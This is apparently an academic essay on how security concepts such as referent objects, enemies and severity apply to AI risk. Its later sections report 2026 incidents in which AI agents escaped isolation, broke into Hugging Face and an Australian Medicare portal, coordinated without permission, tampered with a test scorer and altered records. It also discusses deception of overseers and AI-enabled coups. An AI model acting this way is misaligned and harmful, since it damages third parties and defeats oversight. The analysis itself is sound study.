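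On this basis Welch builds a hierarchy of referent objects and examines four of them: the ecosphere, the state, culture and the individual.

| Referent object | Why protect it | Limit on its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosphere, the part of Earth that sustains life, together with that life | Every creature that can be happy depends on it | Security policy can usefully address only a few of the threats to it |
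| State | It suits present conditions better than the usual alternatives | Some states and governments do not deserve protection |
| Culture | Fast or forced cultural change can do great harm | Cultures always change, so governments can only slow the change and discourage coercion |
| Individual | People have basic needs, and meeting them can also help the ecosphere | The claim covers only basic needs, and Welch thinks meeting them requires a smaller population |

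In *Ecospheric Security* (2022), Welch writes that the ecosphere "must take priority" and must shape how we understand the other three. He discusses those three in order of size, which need not be their order of importance, and stresses that all four depend on one another. He starts with the largest partly to keep readers from putting people at the centre out of habit.

Baldwin's reply to the prime value approach also applies to the ecosphere. We need a working ecosphere, but that does not make every improvement to it more urgent than anything else. Welch can accept this because he expects trade-offs between referent objects.

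Welch's ranking has an odd consequence for AI. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, describes a scenario in which a superintelligent system uses a new virus to eliminate humans. For Sears this would be the worst possible outcome. Welch could still regret the enormous loss of human happiness, but if the virus spared other species, the ecosphere, his most important referent object, would be largely intact.

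### Does the concept belong to the state?

Wæver objects to choosing a referent object in this way. He accepts that in everyday speech anyone can be secure, but says that in international politics "security" names a specific field of practice in which states threaten one another, challenge one another's sovereignty and defend their independence. He finds "no literature, no philosophy, no tradition" of security outside that field, and concludes that the concept "refers to the state".

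Part of Wæver's evidence is how reformers write. Their books and articles are full of phrases such as "not only" and "more than", which suggests to him that they have borrowed the state's concept of security and stretched it, without a general concept of their own. One of his examples is Jessica Tuchman Mathews's 1989 article "Redefining Security", which asked Americans to treat environmental and population problems as matters of national security. Welch thinks this was a clever choice because her readers already accepted that national security justified heavy spending. That explanation supports Wæver's view that the state's concept of security gave the word its political force.

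Wæver also thinks that a concept of security built on the individual has no natural limit. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg defined security as the defence of four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can damage one of these, so almost anything becomes a security problem. Wæver accepts that personal and global events affect security, and he pictures national security as the narrow middle of an hourglass, with influences reaching it from both ends. He is willing to extend the concept to threats against a society, as long as it keeps the logic of threat and defence that developed around states.

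Wæver's historical claim is too strong. Daase describes the meaning of security as narrowest in the 1950s, and Humboldt was writing about the security of citizens a century and a half earlier. "No tradition" is a fairer description of Cold War strategy than of political thought as a whole. Wæver's own school has since studied macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state.

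Welch replies that a definition of security need not name a referent object. "Relative safety from harm" can apply to a person, a wetland or the rule of law, and governments already try to protect all of these. Sears similarly held that the logic of security stays the same whatever the object. Hobson and Corry doubt this. They say the concept took its present shape from about 1940, as governments replaced ministries of war with institutions of national security, and that it changes slowly. Anyone who applies it to humanity may carry over the state's habits, such as dividing the world into "us" and "them" and resorting to emergency measures.

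Wæver is more convincing about what happens when politicians use the word "security" than about what can be secure. A government could agree that an AI-designed virus endangers humanity, and so accept humanity as a referent object, yet decide that health ministries should handle it because intelligence agencies would keep too much secret. Baldwin's advice to name the referent object and the value each time already does much to address the missing limit.

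### Two meanings of "existential"

In security studies, an existential threat is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect (Sears's "referent object"), which may be a state, a regime or an identity. A small party about to lose its last seat in parliament faces an existential threat in this sense. Welch adds that a security threat need not be existential. After 2001 the United States treated Islamist terrorism as a security matter, although no terrorist group could plausibly have destroyed the country.

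The literature on humanity's future uses the word "existential" differently. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten humanity's entire future. His full definition, which Hobson and Corry quote, covers the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, and the risk that it survives but loses for good most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise uses the word to refer to extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

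The table shows how the two meanings sort some invented events.

| Event | Does it threaten a referent object's survival? | Is it an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival uses AI to conquer a country, whose people survive | Yes, the conquered state's | No, unless the conquest ruins humanity's prospects for good |
| AI-written propaganda brings down a government, and voters elect another | Yes, the government's | No |
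| Civilisation collapses and recovers after 500 years | Yes, that of existing states | No, because the loss is not permanent |
| One regime uses AI to oppress the whole world for ever | Yes, that of every other independent state | Yes, even if nobody dies |
| An AI system kills everyone | Yes, humanity's and every state's | Yes, on most readings |

Sears's threshold falls between the two. He would count the collapse of civilisation as an existential threat whether or not people later rebuilt it.

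The last row needs a qualification because Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is broader than humanity. An AI system that outlived us could count as intelligent life from Earth. On a literal reading, human extinction would then be an existential catastrophe only if the future the AI system created was much worse than the one it prevented. Most people who worry about extinction from AI would probably find that test strange.

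Bostrom's definition also fits awkwardly with acquired values, because much of humanity's potential consists of things nobody has yet. A defender could answer that we have the potential now, as a child already has prospects that an injury could take away. On that view, existential risk is a matter of security, but the value at stake is far less definite than a territory or an electricity supply.

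### How AI texts move between referent objects

Confusing the two meanings of "existential threat" can make a bad argument look sound. Someone might argue that advanced AI poses an existential threat, that national security institutions exist to deal with existential threats, and that they should therefore take charge of AI. If the first claim is about the survival of humanity and the second is about the survival of a state, the conclusion does not follow, because an institution that protects one state may be poorly suited to protecting humanity, or may even endanger it.

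In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio lists four kinds of threat under a heading about national security challenges: adversaries who use advanced AI, damage to democratic processes, anyone who gains enough power through superintelligence to escape the rule of law, and AI systems that escape human control. The referent object, meaning what is to be protected, shifts from states to democracy and finally to humanity. Although the heading covers all four kinds, he also uses "national security threats" as the name of the first kind alone.

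He separates the threats because they may need different remedies, and he says that addressing one while neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake. He warns that racing to beat adversaries to artificial general intelligence could greatly increase the dangers to democracy and the danger from uncontrolled AI. His headings are less careful than this reasoning, and a reader who saw only the headings could easily assume that whatever strengthens the nation reduces all four threats.

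Official statements vary in the same way. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and experts in both countries. They looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks and did not search systematically, so their collection doesn't show how common these views are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee in 2023 that "existential risk" means a threat to humanity as a whole. Representative Don Beyer used it for "the end of humanity". Both definitions are close to Bostrom's, and in both the referent object is humanity.

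Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King instead wrote about risks to the American public, some of them catastrophic, and about adversaries and terrorists who could use AI to threaten US national security. They were mainly concerned with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Wasil and Durgin present all of these statements as evidence of concern about long-term security risks. Grouping them this way is reasonable in a survey, but it can make the speakers seem to agree more than they do. Keeping a weapon from America's enemies would address much of the senators' concern, but it might do nothing about an American AI system that nobody can control.

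A Chinese technical standard in the same collection covers an even wider range. It lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among the main security risks of AI, and it also tells companies to treat AI systems that can deceive humans or copy themselves with caution. Such incitement could threaten a regime's survival without threatening humanity. By contrast, a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists refers explicitly to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity".

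### When racing helps the state and endangers humanity

The choice of referent object can reverse a judgement about policy, as an invented example shows. A state is deciding whether to race a rival to build more powerful AI. If it does not race, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will dominate it and a 2 per cent chance of a global AI catastrophe. If it races, the chance of domination falls to 5 per cent, but haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. The two outcomes cannot both happen, and either would end the state's independence.

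| | State does not race | State races |
|---|---|---|
| The rival dominates the state | 20% | 5% |
| Global AI catastrophe | 2% | 8% |
| The state loses its independence either way | 22% | 13% |

Racing makes the state more secure in Baldwin's sense, because the chance of losing its independence falls from 22 to 13 per cent. But it also quadruples the chance of catastrophe, which makes humanity less secure. This is one way a national-security framework could increase the danger to humanity, as Sears feared.

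If individuals are the referent object, the answer depends on what the catastrophe would do. If it would kill everyone, each citizen's chance of dying in it rises from 2 to 8 per cent. Domination might leave most of them alive, though less free. The state's security would then conflict with its own citizens' physical safety.

The state's gain from racing also depends on treating domination and catastrophe as equally bad, since both end its independence. Racing lowers the risk of domination by 15 percentage points and raises the risk of catastrophe by 6. If the state's leaders think a catastrophe would be more than 2.5 times (15/6) as bad as domination, the expected harm from racing exceeds the benefit. They could reach that conclusion while caring only about their own country.

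The example assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, but the rival might speed up in response, which could cancel some of the state's gain and further raise the chance of catastrophe. The example also leaves out alternatives to racing or not racing, such as an agreement with the rival or more research on controlling AI. It omits the benefits of AI, the cost of the race and the interests of third countries, which might fear domination by whichever side wins. The percentages are made up, and real estimates would be contested judgements. People also disagree about whether racing would reduce the danger from a rival.

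The example also assumes that domination by the rival would not be a catastrophe for humanity. If the rival used its victory to impose a permanent and oppressive world order, humanity would lose its potential in Bostrom's sense. If this happened in half of the cases where the rival wins, humanity's total risk would be 12 per cent without racing (2 plus half of 20) and 10.5 per cent with it (8 plus half of 5), so racing would be slightly safer for humanity as well. Racing would be safer for humanity whenever that share exceeded 40 per cent. This calculation assumes that the racing state would never impose such an order itself, and any chance that it would counts against racing.

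## Whether a security threat needs an enemy

In the racing example, the rival was a familiar kind of threat because its leaders might want to dominate other states, but a global AI catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it. Some scholars reserve the word "security" for dangers from a hostile actor, usually an armed one, while others apply it to anything that is likely enough to damage what people value.

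### Organised violence

The American political scientist Stephen Walt gave the best-known statement of the narrow view in 1991, defining security studies as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". In *‘Deepening’ and ‘Widening’*, Tarry traces this definition to the realist assumptions that no authority stands above states, that states matter more than other actors, and that their main aim is to survive. If war is the gravest danger to a state's survival, it makes sense to build the field around war. Under this definition, a water shortage becomes a security matter only when a state threatens or uses force over it. Tarry thinks military definitions may have lasted so long partly because observers can usually tell when one state is using force against another.

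Walt was defining a field of research and may not have meant to define security itself. Baldwin (1995), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, found the definition puzzling because Walt had criticised purely military definitions of security four years earlier. Baldwin also objected that the definition specifies a means but not the goal. He suspected the confusion came partly from equating security interests with "vital interests", which writers typically define as the interests a country will use force to protect. By that definition, a country that would never fight over clean water has no vital interest in it, even if many of its people would die without it.

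Wolfers tied objective security to whether other powers have aggressive aims, so his version depends more on their intentions than on their weapons. A neighbour with a large army need not make a state insecure if it has no aggressive aims, but a weaker one that is planning sabotage might.

In 1991, when several American writers wanted to treat environmental damage as a threat to national security, Daniel Deudney objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that national security had traditionally centred on organised violence, which has little in common with pollution. He added that people wage war deliberately but rarely set out to harm the environment. Pollution isn't distinctively national either, since those who cause it and those who suffer from it often live in the same country. Disease and accidents kill people all the time, but nobody calls them security threats, and people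 call an earthquake a natural disaster. He argued that the term "security threat" loses its analytical use if it covers everything that lowers well-being.

Deudney also argued that armed forces are poorly suited to environmental work. They are secretive and hierarchical, and they train their members to kill, whereas cleaning up the environment requires nearly everyone to change ordinary activities such as building, farming and disposing of waste. He feared that the language of national security would also stir up the emotions people attach to it. Americans might come to resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own, and a sense of crisis tends to produce hasty remedies, such as the failed US programme for synthetic fuels in the 1970s.

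The argument from ordinary speech is the weakest of these, because it only describes how people usually talk, and Deudney himself welcomed experiments with political language. The argument about organisations is more useful. It closely fits the hypothetical loss of influence, where the harm is a side effect of sensible decisions in thousands of offices, and a defence ministry could do little except change how its own staff work.

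### Why an earthquake might count

Richard Ullman, whose 1983 article "Redefining Security" helped start this debate, proposed counting natural disasters as security threats. His full definition depends on how severe and sudden a harm is, and does not require an enemy. Baldwin's definition does not require one either, as his example of building codes showed. In his 1995 article, Baldwin also used his point about breathable air to argue against the realists that a concern for survival gives no reason to count only military threats.

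Baldwin observed that military means cannot solve many of the problems that writers wanted to add to the security agenda, such as pollution, and that specialists in military force had little to offer there. Deudney agreed, but the two differ over how the word "security" affects the people who use it. Deudney expected it to bring military habits into civilian problems, while Baldwin thought governments could use it neutrally, to compare one kind of protection with another. A definition cannot settle this disagreement, because it is partly an empirical question about how officials and voters react to the label.

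Another reason to treat enemies differently from accidents is that enemies look for weak points. Suppose a country's electricity grid has ten control centres, all poorly protected. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a random fault strikes one of them, and a separate 10 per cent chance that someone attacks one. Either event would cause a blackout. The operator then strengthens nine of the centres. A random fault now has only a one in ten chance of striking the weak centre, so the yearly risk of a blackout from faults falls from 10 to 1 per cent. But an attacker who can find the weak centre will choose it, so the risk from attacks stays at 10 per cent.

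Baldwin's definition can accommodate this difference without requiring an enemy, because the probability of damage already includes the effect of an enemy's ability to search. The definition also suggests asking whether an AI system that nobody has told to attack anything behaves like the random fault or like the attacker.

### Safety and security in AI research

AI researchers have made a similar distinction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. It illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, and Bob can recalculate it to see whether anything has changed. But an eavesdropper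 who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice then needs cryptography and a secret key.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under "safety", and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in the same year. The referent object, or thing to be protected, also differs. In "AI security" it is usually the AI system, so a company could guard its model perfectly against thieves and still sell a product that endangers a country.

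By this classification, the invented blackout involves a security problem, because somebody deliberately misuses a model. The bank's biased lending model is a safety problem. The break-in is both, because the company's agent was unsafe and the ministries' computers were insecure. The loss of influence fits neither category well, because every AI system involved may work as its buyers intended.

Lin and colleagues also classify misaligned objectives, goals that differ from what the designers intended, as a safety issue, even when the result might be human extinction. This follows from their definitions, since no malicious person is involved. But their own example gives a reason to doubt the classification. An AI agent trying to get an altered message past Bob could recalculate the checksum just as the eavesdropper does, so Alice would need the secret key against it too. The checksum fails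 because the eavesdropper can look for a way round it, and an AI agent could have that ability without malice.

### AI systems as threat actors

Some national security analysts have dealt with this problem by widening the list of possible enemies. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president at the American research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might behave with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor on the world stage. NSI's summary of a later talk by Mitre, published under the same title (2025), uses the phrase "artificial entities with agency".

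This was one of his five problems. AGI might also give one country a sudden and decisive "wonder weapon", such as a first strike through an enemy's cyber defences. It might shift the balance of military power more broadly, or teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons. The race to build it might also cause instability and even war. Walt could accept most of this list. The wonder weapon and the shift in power concern armed rivals. His field explicitly includes the conditions that make the use of force more likely, so it also covers a war that starts from mutual fear. Teaching people to make weapons would interest him at least when the learners serve an army. Only the independent AI system falls outside Walt's study of states.

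Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) go further in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. Writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they argue that a powerful AI system outside human control could become a "novel class of threat actor" and pose a danger on the scale of a hostile state. They cite research in which large models deceived their overseers and showed some potential to copy themselves without help. They see a blind spot in defence planning, which has prepared for states and other groups of people, because an uncontrolled AI system would have different motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten.

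If they are right, this is an unusual enemy, because strategists have mostly studied opponents who can weigh a threat, strike a bargain or surrender. A system that nobody can deter calls for the remedy Baldwin recommended for earthquakes, which is to lower the chance of damage when one occurs. Unlike an earthquake, though, the system may search for the one weak control centre in ten. The defences therefore have to limit damage, as building codes do, and engineers have to test them against deliberate attempts to find weak points.

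Calling an AI system a "threat actor" also draws attention away from the company that trained it and connected it to a network. Governments can fine a company and inspect its work, which they cannot do to an earthquake or to most foreign armies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, passed messages to one another without permission and looked for help with the test on other companies' systems.

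According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although the company reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The main values at stake were the two companies' control of their own computers and the confidentiality of what was on them. The incident did not threaten any state's territory or independence.

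OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. An outside investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, supports the claim that the actions were a by-product. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, reached a similar conclusion, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

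The word "unintended" fits what OpenAI's staff did better than what the agents did. The agents planned the intrusion, although the harm to Hugging Face was incidental to their goal. In one passage of reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Philosophers can still dispute whether a language model has intentions in the full sense.

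Ordinary attackers often don't want the harm they cause either. A burglar wants the silver and would probably prefer that the owner didn't mind losing it, and a state that invades its neighbour for oil would usually be happy to get the oil without a fight. Anyone who requires "aggressive intentions" must therefore say whether the attacker has to want the harm or only be willing to cause it. If willingness is enough, the agents come much closer to counting as enemies, even though the harm they cause is called "unintended". Requiring the attacker to want the harm would exclude some conquerors too.

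An intention test is also hard to apply in time. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. By then Hugging Face had already contained the attack. A company or government that waited to learn the motive before treating an intrusion as a security matter would leave it uncontained for days.

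The agents' conduct also bears on whether threats can deter AI systems. Greenblatt reports that many agents mistakenly feared the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. This did not stop them from cheating. They worked on ways to make the cheating look legitimate, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. One incident with unusually persistent models cannot show how AI systems in general respond to penalties, but it suggests that an AI system may respond to an expected punishment by hiding the offence, as people sometimes do.

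Walt and Deudney would not count the event as a security matter, because nobody used or threatened organised violence. Baldwin would count it as a failure of Hugging Face's security, whoever or whatever caused it. OpenAI avoided choosing between safety and security. Its technical report calls the incident a "warning shot" and has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

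### The Medicare portal

The invented break-in closely resembles a real case in Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

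The damage was slight. The agent read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The intrusion most clearly affected one value, the government's control over who may read its files. The Australian agency learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, whereas the ministries in the invented case told the company. OpenAI had known for about a month by then, and it sent its notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

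Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the event "obviously unacceptable" and expressing "extreme concern". His deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the agency that runs the portal had rated the impact "low". These descriptions are compatible if officials objected to the unauthorised entry and the long silence but had little concern about the files themselves.

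Albanese and Marles also disagreed with OpenAI over how to describe the agent. Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and Marles said it had chosen to "scale the fence", both of which make it sound like a trespasser. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, contrasted the accidental use of agents, "which is what happened here", with intentional use by others. Kwon describes his company's aims accurately. But an accident in which a program finds a way past a barrier is a strange one, and a better barrier would have to be good enough to stop a trespasser.

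The official response did not depend on finding an enemy. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped to investigate, as it might have after an intrusion by a foreign power. This weakens Deudney's argument about organisations when it is applied to AI. Soldiers and environmental workers do different jobs, but the people who fix a security flaw in a computer system do much the same job whether a spy or a misdirected AI agent exploited it.

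In September, Marles said that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In November, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had not broken any current law. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government nevertheless accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include a regulator with power to penalise AI developers and a duty to report incidents. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Such an offence would hold the company responsible without requiring proof that anybody wanted the intrusion, and without treating the agent as either a foreign enemy or an act of nature.

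Suppose a foreign intelligence service had read the same files. The damage so far would be identical, but many people would find it more alarming, and with good reason, because a spy is likely to come back, look for more sensitive systems and use what he finds against the country. Baldwin's definition can take account of hostile intent as evidence of further damage to come. Other evidence can also suggest further damage. Information Age reported in October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents. If unauthorised entry is that common, a government has reason to expect more of it even if no agent is hostile to the country.

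Neither event damaged anything that most people would call a core value, so neither tests the enemy requirement at high stakes. A variation on the invented blackout does test it. Suppose an agent told to collect electricity prices breaks into the grid's control system and shuts it down by mistake. Hospitals and homes lose power for several days in winter, as they would after a deliberate attack. Once engineers found the cause, a follower of Wolfers would stop classing the blackout as a security matter, and the government could rule out retaliation. But the government would want the same emergency powers during the blackout as in an attack, and it would need to guard against the same weakness afterwards.

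### Enemies inside the state

Many narrow definitions require an enemy abroad. Leffler wrote of protecting domestic core values from external threats. On Tarry's reading, Walt's definition also excludes threats from within, even a government that poses an immediate and lethal danger to its own citizens. But the words she quotes from Walt do not mention borders, and troops who surround a parliament are plainly using military force, so the restriction comes from his assumptions about states.

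A coup is the obvious difficulty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. So far, anyone trying to take over a state has needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do the work of these people depends much less on their consent. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into systems that others rely on, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems.

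Hostile aims, organised violence and foreign origin come together in an invasion, but other cases separate them.

| Event | Organised violence? | A person with hostile aims? | From outside the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackout caused by an attacker | Only if sabotage counts as violence | Yes | Depends on the attacker |
| AI-aided coup | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Medicare intrusion | No | No | Yes |
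| Loss of influence | No | No | No |
| Biased lending | No | Not necessarily | No |

The requirement that a threat be foreign is hard to defend for core values such as self-government. If a foreign army abolished elections, every definition so far would treat that as a security matter, and citizens lose the same thing when their own generals abolish them. In computer security, Lin and colleagues count a malicious insider as an adversary, just as they do a foreign hacker. By their definition, an employee who plants a secret loyalty in an AI model has breached its security.

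Mohammed Ayoob, a scholar of security in the Third World, dropped the requirement for an enemy because most armed conflicts since 1945 have taken place within states. As Tarry reports, he defined security in relation to vulnerabilities, "both internal and external", that could bring down or significantly weaken a state's territorial or institutional structures or its regime. He also distinguished a state's "security hardware" (its control of coercive force) from its "security software" (its legitimacy and integration). An AI-aided coup would be dangerous partly because it could let rulers rely on the hardware alone.

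Ayoob's definition supports opposite verdicts when the plotter already governs. A president who uses AI systems to cancel elections and ignore the courts weakens the state's institutions but strengthens the regime. Counting domestic enemies as security threats also lets rulers put that label on their critics. The Chinese standard that lists incitement against the socialist system among AI's main security risks shows how easily an official list can include political speech. Legislators could reduce both problems by protecting the rules that decide who governs rather than the people currently in power. The president's coup would then count as a security threat, but an election campaign against the president would not.

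Some writers think a security threat needs neither an enemy nor a foreign source. Baldwin's 1995 article discusses Peter Peterson, who recalled that the US National Security Council's early working definition of national security was preserving the country as a free nation with its "fundamental institutions and values intact". Peterson concluded that a crisis in education and too little investment now endangered American security more than foreign armies did. The definition he quoted clearly covers a coup, but his use of it shows how easily it can expand to include most of domestic policy.

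A definition of security threats that requires a deliberate opponent, at home or abroad, would include the coup but exclude the schools and the gradual loss of influence. After twenty years of handing work to AI systems, citizens might have as little influence over their institutions as they would after a coup, and might find that influence just as hard to regain. There would be no plotters to arrest, and most citizens would have supported the changes as they happened.

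## How severe and how sudden the harm must be

Richard Ullman's 1983 definition of a threat to national security doesn't require an enemy, but the harm must be severe enough and, in some cases, sudden enough. *The New Security Thinking* (Florini and Simmons, 1998) quotes the definition in full. An action or sequence of events qualifies if it threatens "drastically and over a relatively brief span of time" to make life worse for the people of a state. It also qualifies if it threatens "significantly to narrow the range of policy choices" open to the government, or to private people, groups and companies within the state.

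"Drastically" excludes small losses, such as a rise in bus fares. "Over a relatively brief span of time" excludes losses that arrive slowly, even large ones, such as the decline of a mining region over forty years. The second condition does not mention speed, but the word "significantly" excludes minor limits on choice, such as those almost any new law imposes on somebody.

Ullman thought many non-military dangers deserved attention and money on a scale similar to military ones, and were not getting them. He no longer required a foreign army, so he needed another way to separate security threats from ordinary misfortunes, and the qualifiers probably served that purpose. The qualifier about speed fits his own examples badly, because they included scarcity caused by population growth and the strain that growing Third World cities put on fragile governments, which both take decades. He may have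 meant brief by the standards of a nation's history, or expected these dangers to count under the second condition.

There is still a sensible argument for requiring harm to be sudden. Voters, courts and markets can usually deal with slow harm without emergency powers. A town that loses its seafront over two hundred years, for example, can move inland one street at a time, but it would need rescue boats if the loss happened overnight. This argument assumes, however, that these institutions keep working while the harm builds up.

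### Baldwin's objection and Ullman's second thoughts

Baldwin complained that the adverbs in Ullman's definition of security rule out minor security threats "by conceptual fiat". He made the same objection to Barry Buzan, who reserved the label "security" for concerns that merit the urgency it conveys, and to defining security in terms of core values.

One can reply that the adverbs describe the harm, not its probability. Suppose an event would ruin a country within a week but has a one in ten million chance of happening this year. A government could call it a security threat under Ullman's definition and reasonably spend nothing on it. The definition therefore excludes only threats of minor harm, and still covers unlikely threats of major harm. Baldwin could answer that a thief who copies one unimportant file has still breached a ministry's security. That is true of security in general,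 but Ullman was defining threats to national security, and few people would count the theft as one.

Baldwin has a better case against requiring the harm to be sudden. He wanted each analyst to state the time period under discussion. If one harm takes a year and another takes twenty, but both leave a country in the same condition, a definition that requires speed excludes the slower one before anyone has compared them.

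Ullman later narrowed his proposal for a different reason. Florini and Simmons quote him as writing in 1995 that if "national security" covered every serious and urgent threat, people would need another term for threats from foreign armies. He now described environmental degradation and urban violence as threats to well-being. He wrote that calling something a national security problem "accomplishes nothing except obfuscation" when the solution is unlikely to involve the state's "organs of violence".

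This later test depends on the remedy instead of the harm. The hypothetical winter blackout might pass, because a government could respond to the attacker with force. The loss of influence would fail however bad it became, because soldiers cannot restore voters' influence. That loss would still matter, and other writers who shared Ullman's later view continued to stress non-military problems. But a government can apply the test only once it has some idea of what the remedy would be, and for many harms from AI it does not yet have one.

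### Decisive and accumulative risk

Writers on existential risk have also disagreed about how sudden the harm must be. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds that they usually imagine an abrupt catastrophe. She quotes Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total.

The decisive hypothesis, as she calls it, is that a superintelligent AI system causes a sudden, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. The system kills people so they cannot switch it off, then uses their bodies as raw material.

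Under her accumulative hypothesis, many "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The damage comes from several AI systems affecting different parts of society, with effects that make one another worse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Attackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they read or the institutions that govern them, they cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

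The blackouts in Kasirzadeh's story are easily sudden enough for Ullman's definition. The winter blackout among the four invented cases is sudden too, but that country has its power back within days. Kasirzadeh's blackouts do more harm partly because the attack hits three continents and partly because slower changes have already weakened society when the power fails. A government that counted only sudden harms would protect the grid but ignore the changes that had made losing it so dangerous. Ullman's phrase "sequence of events" allows those changes to count, provided that someone treats them as one sequence.

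Kasirzadeh also uses the hypothesis to question the usual division between existential and social risks, which writers generally base on scope and whether society can recover. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that harms such as surveillance and discrimination can add up to an existential one, though she does not claim that all of them do. Biased lending across a whole country might help destroy trust in institutions, but one bank's biased model might contribute almost nothing.

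She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, since most of what the pandemic disrupted started up again.

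Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh calls this complexity an advantage because it directs attention to early warning signs and critical thresholds. She proposes simulations to refine the hypothesis, but admits that the necessary monitoring would take a great deal of development. Until it exists, a government that agrees with her might still not know whether it is approaching a collapse.

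She also recommends central controls for decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies for accumulative ones. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds with the others, much as financial regulators do.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends with a dramatic trigger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that does not need one. They argue that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought to function.

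US consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Businesses produce what people want because people have money, which they have mainly because businesses need their work.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has reason to educate them and give them some say. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. This dependence is weaker in states that live mostly on oil revenue. They tax their citizens less, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

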